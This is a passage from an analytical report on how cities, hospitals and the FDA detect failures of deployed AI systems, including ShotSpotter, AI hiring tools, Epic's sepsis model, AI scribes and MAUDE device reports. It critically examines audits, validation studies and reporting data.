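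Californian cities are only slightly better placed. In 2023, Los Angeles asked the commission to let cities permit driverless services and set their scale. The commission refused to delegate its authority and pointed out that local police could enforce the traffic code. At the time, that power was of little use against a car with no driver. A human driver who fails to give way to a fire engine pays $490 and gets a point on their licence, but the state did not approve rules allowing police to cite the company for a moving violation until April 2026, as Zhou (2026) reported in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A city without powers of its own has to persuade someone else to act, and San Francisco's officials observed that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending.

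### Matching gunshot alerts to police findings

A city has more power over a system it pays for, but its staff may find it harder to tell whether the system works. New York's police use ShotSpotter, a network of more than 2,000 microphones used to detect gunfire. Software classifies each sound, an employee of the vendor reviews it, usually in under a minute, and the police get an alert if the reviewer thinks it was a gunshot. Officers often find nothing when they arrive, and they cannot tell whether the sound was a firework or a shot fired by someone who has left.

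The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, matched alerts with what officers had found. The police already kept a list of alerts with the result of each initial investigation. An alert counted as confirmed if officers recovered a gun or ballistic evidence, or if there was video, a victim, an eyewitness, an arrest or a 911 call reporting a shooting. It was "unfounded" if they established another cause, such as firecrackers, and "unconfirmed" if they could not establish anything. For June 2023, the auditors also matched this list by hand to a separate public record of police calls to find out how long officers spent on each alert.

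Of the 940 alerts that month, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent) and judged 47 unfounded (5 per cent). The other 771 remained unconfirmed. Officers spent about 427 hours on the alerts not confirmed as shootings. In the eight months the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8 to 20 per cent.

ShotSpotter may be wrong less than 87 per cent of the time, because an unconfirmed alert can still be a real gunshot. Someone can fire into the air and drive off, a revolver leaves no casings on the ground, and casings from other guns are easy to miss in the dark. The police also said that later evidence sometimes confirms a shooting, but they do not update the list when it does. The share of June alerts that were real could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if every unconfirmed alert was a false alarm, to 95 per cent, if every one was a gunshot. The police could narrow that range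 by following up a random sample of unconfirmed alerts for a few weeks, which would cost much less than the $45 million they had already paid for the system.

The audit is on firmer ground about the contract. ShotSpotter had to score at least 90 per cent on this measure:

alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in January 2022 the company sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, which gave it a failing score of 84 per cent. The formula counts every alert as a success, confirmed or not, so another hundred alerts, all for fireworks, would have raised the score to 91 per cent, a pass. A miss counts only if the police know that a shooting took place. If 8 to 20 per cent of the 102 alerts were confirmed, as in the months that the auditors sampled, the system caught between 8 and 20 confirmed shootings and failed to report 20. Its detection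 rate would then be roughly 30 to 50 per cent, far below 84. This estimate is rough and perhaps harsh, because the police learn of missed shootings from 911 calls or patrols, and those are the shootings most likely to leave evidence.

ShotSpotter replied that the audit used the wrong metrics, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The police responded similarly, arguing that the system gets officers to victims sooner and that dropping it could endanger the public. The data partly support them. Officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, and nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings. Those 33 shootings are the best evidence that the microphones help, but the police had not been counting them. The comptroller later refused to register a contract extension, mainly because it broke procurement rules, according to the New York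 City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

Auditors can examine only the systems they know about. New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, a weakness that state auditors criticised in August 2026 (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual list included a record number of tools.

### Two complaints in two years

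Cities have a harder time observing the AI that private employers use. New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, relying mainly on complaints.

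The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The department had received two complaints in that time, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The auditors made 12 test complaint calls to 311. Operators routed three correctly and sent eight to the state's labour department, which does not enforce the city's law.

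Bad routing explains only a small part of why there were so few complaints. If real callers got through as often as the auditors did, the two complaints received would mean only about eight attempts, in a city with millions of workers.

Nor was it because employers were obeying the law. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews examined bias audits that companies had posted, so they would have missed an employer that ignored the law and posted nothing.

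Many employers seem to have posted nothing. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit and found them for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Most of the others may be within the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. This means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and need not tell anyone the result, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was never subject to it.

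Job applicants are even worse off. The city's complaint page invites people to report an employer that used a hiring tool without the required audit or notice. But applicants would learn about the tool from that notice, so when an employer doesn't give it, the people most likely to complain don't know a tool was used. They get only a rejection or no answer, which is also what most applicants get when a human reads their application.

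Even an applicant who receives the notice cannot tell from her own result whether the tool is biased. The audits measure bias with an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.6, which would worry most auditors. Each of the 70 rejected women knows only that she was rejected, because the difference in pass rates appears only in the employer's or the developer's records.

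In San Francisco, a firefighter with a driverless car parked on the hose sees the whole failure, so a hotline that staff answer and a regulator that collects the reports would help a great deal. The New York police had most of the records they needed to judge ShotSpotter but had never put them together. A better phone line would do little for job applicants, who can't see the failure as the firefighter can. Somebody with access to the hiring tool has to test it, or compare its decisions across groups, without waiting for a complaint. In its response to the audit, the department promised to train its staff to handle complaints. It also promised to interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate, which is more likely to uncover failures.

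## Hospitals: local testing and feedback from clinicians

Unlike New York's job applicants, hospitals can check an AI model's predictions without waiting for a complaint, because their records show what eventually happened to each patient. The best-known check of this kind concerned sepsis, a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three people who die in American hospitals has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure that a patient has sepsis until later. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

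### Michigan's test of the Epic Sepsis Model

By 2021 hundreds of hospitals were using the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. To define sepsis independently of the model, the team counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a relevant diagnostic code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. This gave 2,552 cases, or 7 per cent of stays.

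University of Michigan researchers used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how well Epic's model distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient from the first group a higher score than one from the second. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers got 0.63.

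At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total. Of these, 843 (about one in eight) were sepsis cases. The model caught 33 per cent of all sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18 per cent of them. Most of the correct alerts can't have helped much, because doctors had given antibiotics in good time in all but 183 of the 843 cases. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

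Epic's figures differ from Michigan's largely because the two defined sepsis, and dated its onset, differently. Epic had used billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and had dated onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had in effect trained its model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A score that rises after a doctor orders antibiotics looks accurate in the data but gives the doctor no new information. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients, but he did not think its analysis was wrong. A later Michigan study supported the suspicion that the model was picking up on doctors' decisions, finding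 that it could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Epic replied in 2021 that the researchers had assumed a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, and that a higher one, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported. This answers only part of the criticism, because a higher threshold also means more missed patients and cannot improve the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Two public hospitals in Houston also used the researchers' threshold of 6 in 2023, on Epic's recommendation.

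In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) checked the Houston alerts against 145,885 emergency department visits. They report that the model caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends. This figure slightly overstates the model's performance because it leaves out septic patients whose alert came at some other time. Of all 5,433 sepsis cases, 10 per cent began within six hours after an alert. In half of the cases with an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

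In outside tests, this first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 paper. A comparison of nine hospitals found that the model did worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the model will perform as well or as poorly there as it did at Michigan.

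### From the finding to a better model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Company documents obtained by the news site STAT showed that Epic was moving to a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and was now advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it (STAT, *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*). Both changes match outside criticisms. Epic says it began development in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*), so the paper cannot have prompted the work, though it may have influenced what the company changed.

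The new version has done much better in outside tests. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems just after each had installed it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which the researchers left running silently, got between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

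The new version was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others, but it still produced many false alarms. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would flag 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, though this was about twice the old version's share. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The 60 per cent also excludes some patients who fell ill very early. Epic advises against relying on a score in the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and at Michigan 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the criteria during that time. Counting them as misses would lower the share caught there from 60 to 42 per cent.

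The best argument for local testing is that the same model can need very different alert thresholds at different hospitals. Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14 to catch 60 per cent of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients, and the software would not have revealed the problem. Each site had already adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the study cannot show how the model performs in a hospital that skips that step.

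Testing against records can miss some failures, though. The 2026 study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so its count of failures leaves out any case that both the doctors and the model missed. Alerts can also make the model seem more accurate than it is, because a doctor who sees one may order the tests and drugs that define a case. The researchers found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

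Hospitals were slow to act on the finding. Michigan published its results in a medical journal, since hospitals do not have to report disappointing accuracy to the FDA. Houston's public hospitals switched on the first version in December 2022, 18 months after the paper appeared. Michigan's own health system used the first version to alert staff until it installed the second in November 2024. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still on the first. Each of Epic's customers has to decide whether to adopt the second version, fit it to local data and install it, whereas Waymo could update every car in its fleet within two weeks.

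### Which hospitals can test

Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to test it on its own patients. In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and her co-authors analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 65 per cent of which used predictive models. Among these users, 61 per cent said they had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent said they had tested them for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported.

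The latest figures on testing come from a 2024 survey. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy. It found that 71 per cent had tested all or most, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and found that 47 per cent of hospitals with models checked most or all of them for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after installation. A third did none of these three things for most of their models.

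These figures probably overstate how much testing goes on. The survey question was whether anyone had evaluated the models "using data from your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can truthfully answer yes if its parent organisation tested the model at a big city hospital 100 miles away. The Epic results show how misleading that can be. One person answered for each hospital, usually the head of IT, and 15 per cent did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy. A yes could also mean anything from a quick look at last month's alerts to a study like Michigan's, which covered 38,455 stays and used its own definition of sepsis.

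Independent hospitals are furthest behind in testing. Only 41 per cent of those with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76 per cent of hospitals that belong to a larger system. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024, though independent hospitals use fewer models, which limits the harm. Government-owned hospitals (53 per cent) and small rural "critical access" hospitals (59 per cent) also tested less than average.

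Nong and her colleagues suggest that some hospitals skip testing because of the cost, a lack of technical staff or financial incentive, or a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. They also found that testing was more common in hospitals that had built their own models than in those that took one from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that use a vendor's model have more need to test it for safety, because they know less about where it might fail.

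Small hospitals also have few cases to test with. If a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 7 per cent develop sepsis, it has 70 cases. If the model catches a third of them, the hospital can be fairly confident that the true share is between about 22 and 44 per cent. That range is narrow enough to show that a model meant to catch most cases is failing, but too wide to detect a five-point decline since last year. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to set monitoring standards for the companies that sell AI devices and to help with the infrastructure that hospitals lack. The request is self-interested, but it makes sense for a vendor with hundreds of customers to do work that a hospital with 25 beds cannot.

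### Doctors' comments on AI scribes

The survey's questions about testing concerned predictive models, but by 2025 the most common use of AI in American hospitals was the AI scribe, which records a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to correct and sign. In Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 73 per cent of hospitals reported using AI scribes. It is unclear whether a scribe counts as a medical device under US rules. A scribe is also harder to test than a sepsis model, because hospitals have no set of correct notes to compare its drafts with. However, the doctor who was in the room knows what the patient said and reads the draft soon afterwards.

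Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, examined comments from doctors using an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), an early example of pooling individual reports about AI. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians there used a scribe made by Abridge in 50,123 patient visits. The app let them type a comment about any note. They left 467 comments, covering 0.93 per cent of visits. All of them came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151, nearly a third of the total.

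The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings, then read the groups. They set aside 77 comments that were positive, uninformative or irrelevant to safety, and regrouped the remaining 390. The largest group, with 72 comments (18.5 per cent), concerned medication: misspelled drug names, wrong doses, or instructions for tapering a drug that were too vague to follow. Other comments described notes that omitted surgical risks the doctor had discussed, attributed one person's words to another, or listed a condition the patient did not have. The label "safety-related" is too broad for all 390 comments, since some complain about formatting and overly formal language. But a wrong dose in a patient's record is clearly a safety problem, and 72 comments about medication justify an investigation.

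The second-largest group had 67 comments, almost as many as medication, and all concerned sleep medicine, such as missing symptoms of sleep disorders or a missing phone number for the sleep centre. The group appears to come from one sleep specialist who commented a great deal, so its size does not show that the scribe had particular trouble with sleep patients. If a cardiologist and a surgeon saw just as many errors but corrected them without commenting, the results would not show the problems in their specialties. The researchers conclude only that the sleep problems existed, not that they were worse than problems elsewhere.

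Counting physicians instead of comments would have shrunk this group to almost nothing, and a hospital should probably look at both counts. It should still keep the specialist's comments, because the phone number was presumably missing as reported, and a doctor who reports the same fault dozens of times may be the only person at the hospital in a position to notice it. The researchers tried a simple automatic correction for heavy commenters, but it did not work well.

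UCSF also surveyed users of all its scribes and analysed 428 answers from 279 physicians. Some said the notes were accurate and needed little editing. Others described invented diagnoses and examination findings, or incorrect vaccination records. Several physicians complained about how much editing the notes needed, which helps explain the lack of feedback in the app. A doctor who has just spent time correcting a note has little reason to spend more time describing the correction.

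### Counting the errors directly

Most clinicians gave no feedback, so finding out how many errors they saw requires comparing notes with what was said. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for three commercial scribes in *One note in three*, though not at UCSF. They gave each product the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were British, recorded by real clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, many with details intended to cause errors.

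An AI model then checked every note 12 times. In each of the first 11 passes it looked for one known kind of error, and in the last it looked for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and judged 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. For each of these, two AI models from different companies read the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject the finding if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Many describe the same mistake found twice, so the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

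At least one of these errors appeared in 31.3 per cent of the notes, plus or minus about four points. Many of the errors involved allergies and medication. Two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. In one case the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash.

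AI models counted the errors, and two clinicians checked some of the findings. A physician on the research team reviewed 21 findings the models had accepted, without knowing the models' verdicts, and upheld 20. An outside clinician upheld 12 out of 12. Both also reviewed a few findings that the models had rated important but rejected, and considered every one a real error. The headline rate is therefore a strict count. When the researchers told the same model to require less proof, the share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9 to 79 per cent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the notes in the sample contained an error.

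If UCSF's scribe had made errors in 31 per cent of its notes, about 15,700 notes would have been faulty, compared with only 390 comments. Dividing the comments by the faulty notes would not give a meaningful estimate of the share of errors doctors report. The choice of standard alone could put the number of faulty notes anywhere from 14,000 to 48,600. The audit tested three unnamed products in versions from the summer of 2026, two years after UCSF's comments began. The audited scribes also had no access to patient records, which in a hospital often supply names and dates. Excluding errors that involve invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8 per cent. Doctors also comment on things that the audit would not count, such as a bullet point that should have been a paragraph.

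The weaker conclusion, that most errors went unreported, still holds. Even if UCSF's scribe made errors only a tenth as often as the audited scribes, it would have produced nearly 1,600 faulty notes, four times the number of comments. For most errors to have been reported, the scribe would also have to have worked almost perfectly for 415 physicians while failing repeatedly for the other 55. The unreported errors did not necessarily harm anyone, since many doctors will have corrected the draft before signing it.

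A hospital could estimate fairly cheaply what share of the errors in its notes get reported. It would take a random sample of visits, keep the recordings with the patients' consent, have clinicians check the notes against the recordings, and count how many of the errors they found had already been reported.

### What happens to a comment

Getting more comments is useful only if someone acts on them. Canvas Medical, which makes electronic health record software, has published an unusually detailed account of how it handled comments on its AI scribe, Hyperscribe. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by company staff and outside clinicians, describes 107 comments from doctors between September and December 2025.

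Canvas linked each comment to an internal investigation record and had six labels for the outcome. Staff could record that they had fixed the problem, asked the doctor for more detail, explained that the software was working as designed, noted a request for a new feature, set up a customised version, or opened a longer investigation. The paper's example of a problem that needed a longer investigation is one patient's data appearing in another's record, with the cause unclear.

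In one case where the process worked well, a doctor commented that the note was nearly perfect, except that it had recorded the psychiatric problems of the patient's father as the patient's own. Hyperscribe turns the recording into a transcript, the transcript into a list of instructions, and the instructions into entries in the patient's chart, and it can keep a log of every stage. Engineers traced the mistake to the second stage, where the prompt (the written directions to the AI model) was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a transcription service that was better at recognising speakers. After that, only two more comments reported the problem. UCSF's doctors could describe such an error equally well, but only the developer of their scribe could have traced its source this way.

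Every comment had an investigation record, but the results table lists only 19 outcomes, six of them fixes. The company did not assign outcomes to another 26 comments, which contained praise. Readers therefore cannot tell what happened to dozens of complaints, though one fix may have settled several of them.

Canvas presents the changing mix of comments as evidence that the process improved the product. Between September and December, the share of comments reporting errors fell from 79 to 30 per cent, and the share that were positive rose from 14 to 45 per cent. The December percentages could be based on as few as 20 comments, and the paper does not give the number of visits in each month. Doctors who disliked the early version may also have stopped using it or stopped commenting. The fall in reports of speakers being mixed up is better evidence because it followed a specific fix to a known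 cause, but there were only eight such comments in total.

The company's own experiments also suggest that the fixes contributed less than its summary implies. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking standards for what a good note should contain in each of 823 cases, and Canvas scored seven versions of Hyperscribe against those standards. The first four versions, which included changes to prompts and to the structure of the software, all had median scores of about 84 per cent. The median rose to 95 per cent when the company switched to newer AI models. The paper concludes that better models contributed more than the other changes.

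Still, the comments revealed problems that the benchmark could not, because it scored only finished notes. For example, one doctor complained that a paused recording could not be stopped without first resuming it, and Canvas redesigned the controls.

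## Medical device reports: what studies of the FDA database found

Canvas's engineers learned of their scribe's mistakes because they received doctors' comments directly, but such comments are seldom shared outside a hospital and its supplier. MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, covers the whole country, so it should make it easier to notice when a dozen hospitals have the same problem. Several teams have searched it for failures of AI devices and found hundreds of reports, but few that clearly describe an AI model making a mistake.

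### Finding the reports that concern AI

MAUDE does not record whether a device uses AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a search of several regulators' databases in which researchers had to screen reports by hand, because the standard device-type codes include none for AI and language-processing software was not accurate enough. In the United States, researchers usually start from the FDA's list of authorised AI devices and look for reports on each one. They can match on the authorisation number, which is precise but missing from many reports, or on the names of the product and its maker, which finds more reports but also more irrelevant ones. One search by name returned 11,848 reports for a single device, and the researchers could not confirm that the device used machine learning.

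The list is only a rough guide to which devices use AI. The FDA compiles it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in authorisation documents, and says it is incomplete. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 399 of the list's 1,614 entries in 2026 were ultrasound machines, CT scanners and similar equipment, in which AI typically does something like reduce image noise. A report that the moving arm of such a machine hit a patient therefore counts as a report on an AI device.

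The number of reports a study finds depends on its method. Babic and colleagues linked 823 devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched reports to devices by authorisation number and found 489 reports on 36 of 691 devices. It found none for the other 655, but this does not show that those devices work well.

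### What the reports contain

Of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined, 857 (91 per cent) were labelled "malfunction", 84 "injury" and two "death". Two products accounted for 63 per cent of the reports: a system that identifies microbes in patients' samples (319) and a home blood glucose meter that works with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of the reports, but this conflicts with their own table, where the four most common product types account for 776, or 82 per cent.

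This concentration does not show that the two products are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used them, and their makers may be more diligent than others about reporting. A platform for remotely monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both were of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone.

The glucose meter's place in the count is also debatable. Other researchers who searched MAUDE left out the glucose meters they found because the authorisation documents showed no sign of machine learning in the meters themselves. Some of the complaints about this meter had ordinary causes, such as a customer using expired test strips.

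The reports leave out much of what an investigator would want to know. None gives the setting in which the event happened, and 32 per cent lack its date. According to the paper, 73 per cent do not show whether the reporter was a health professional, although its counts (610 of 943) come to 65 per cent. Reports on other devices also have gaps, and 90 per cent of them lack the setting, but the AI reports were worse on every field that Babic and colleagues checked. The setting probably matters more for AI than for most devices because the same software can do well in one hospital and badly in another, as happened with the sepsis model. Manufacturers cannot always fill the gaps. In one case, the glucose meter's maker wrote that the user had refused to go through the problem with its staff.

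The labels can also mislead. Both "death" reports came from relatives of people who had used the glucose meter. One death was unrelated to the meter, and nothing suggested that the meter contributed to the other. An "injury" report concerned HeartFlow, a heart test based on patients' scans. A patient received a negative result but later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to an analyst, not the software. The report was still worth filing because the hospital had received a wrong result, but it should not be counted as an AI error.

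Handley and colleagues (2024), writing in *npj Digital Medicine*, assessed whether 429 reports on AI devices were related to AI. They judged that 25.2 per cent possibly were and that 34.5 per cent had too little information to tell. At most, about 60 per cent of the reports concerned the AI, and the real share could be far lower. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) used a cruder test, counting reports that mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Of 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list, at least 115, or 8 per cent, did so. That count would miss a report that mentioned only a wrong reading.

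A report can be hard to interpret even when it attributes the problem directly to the AI. The FDA received a report that Sonio Detect, which labels parts of the foetus in ultrasound images, was mislabelling body parts. Samsung Medison, its owner, said the report did not indicate any safety issue. The FDA also received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other incidents to the way data was displayed but declined to explain each one fully, so outsiders cannot check its count.

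### Failures that no single patient can reveal

Filling out the forms better would not solve the whole problem, because some of the most important failures of AI models do not show up in any one patient. The duty to report malfunctions works for a defect like a snapped wire, but one case is often not enough to tell whether a model that deals in probabilities performed as intended.

Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80 per cent. If the patient is healthy, the model has not necessarily made an error, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if 100 patients get that score and only 30 of them have the disease, the score is far too high. The doctors of the 70 healthy patients could not have discovered this from their own cases.

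Drift, the loss of accuracy as patients or diseases change, is hard to see for the same reason. Suppose a model that used to catch 90 per cent of cancers now catches 80 per cent. At a hospital with 50 cancers a year, it will miss ten instead of five, and each miss will look like the occasional error that everyone expected. A doctor can't detect a model's racial bias from one patient, just as a job applicant can't detect it from one rejection. A model developed in New York may do badly in California while running exactly as designed, so the Californian hospital would see no malfunction to report.

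A model is unstable if it gives very different results for patients who are alike in every way that matters medically. For example, a skin cancer model might rely on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so wrongly flag harmless moles on paler patients. Detecting this kind of fault requires comparing only two patients, but a MAUDE report doesn't allow even that because it describes one event.

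Doctors may also find a tool so unhelpful that they stop looking at its output. Few would think of that as a malfunction, and the manufacturer may never hear about it.

Tests like Michigan's of the sepsis model can find most of these problems. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should do some of this work themselves and report quarterly on performance, changes to the training data and changes in where hospitals use the device.

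### Errors in how people use the devices

The FDA's MAUDE database is better at showing what happens when people misunderstand a device. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports, dated 2015 to October 2021, on devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266. In 82 per cent of the reports, the main problem was getting data into the device, for example because a scan stopped halfway. Only 25 were mainly about an algorithm producing a wrong result. Sixteen per cent of the reports described actual harm.

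Of the 266 reports, 18 concerned errors by users and 248 concerned the devices themselves. Ten of the user-error reports (56 per cent) involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the device reports (13 per cent). Reports of user error were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

The ratio probably exaggerates the danger of misuse. Manufacturers must report some malfunctions even if nobody gets hurt, whereas a person who misreads a result and comes to no harm has little reason to report it. Harmless user errors are therefore likely missing from the 18.

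Still, some of these reports describe a problem that no test of the algorithm would have found. Five people had heart attacks around the time they used a home heart monitor that reported a normal rhythm. The monitor detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, as its labelling states, so the manufacturer classed all five cases as user errors. The algorithm may have been right about the rhythm every time, but the users wanted to know whether they needed an ambulance, and one put off going to hospital because of the result.

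### Do reports give early warning of recalls?

If reports to MAUDE work as a warning system, devices with reports should be more likely to need a recall later. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8 per cent). The researchers searched for each device in MAUDE and in a collection of field safety notices (manufacturers' announcements of corrective action) from regulators in 18 European countries.

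| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

These large differences are based on small groups of devices with reports. Ren and colleagues also calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups after allowing for other differences between the devices. Compared with devices in neither source, the ratio was 2.77 for devices in both, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.87 to 14.28. Given the model and its assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies in that range, which runs from a slightly lower risk of recall to one about 14 times as high. For devices with European notices only, the ratio was 4.28 (1.01 to 13.10). For devices in MAUDE only, the paper's estimated recall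 risks for a typical device imply a ratio of about 1, or no difference.

The ratios are much smaller than the raw percentages suggest, partly because the model also includes the type of problem reported. Only devices with reports or notices have a problem type, so it accounts for some of the association. The ratio was 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71) for problems with how people used the device and 3.09 (0.90 to 12.87) for reports with too little information to classify. The researchers counted a ratio as evidence of higher risk if it had at least an 80 per cent probability of being above 1, a fairly lenient standard.

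The more serious problem is that Ren and colleagues do not describe separating reports made before a recall from those made after it. They gave each device a single yes or no for each source, covering everything published up to August 2024. A recall can prompt reports, because customers who hear about it look for the same fault. The European notices are even less suitable as warnings. If a company recalls a product in the United States and sends a notice about the same fault to hospitals in Germany, the device counts as both flagged and recalled, although nobody had any warning. Eight recalls among 16 devices therefore cannot show that reports predict recalls.

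Even counting reports that arrived after the recall, 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. So at most 21 could have had a warning that the researchers' search would find, though a search by name may have missed some reports. A proper test would count only the reports that arrived before each recall, and would compare each recalled device with others that had been on the market for as long. MAUDE records the date on which the FDA received each report, so someone could run this test.

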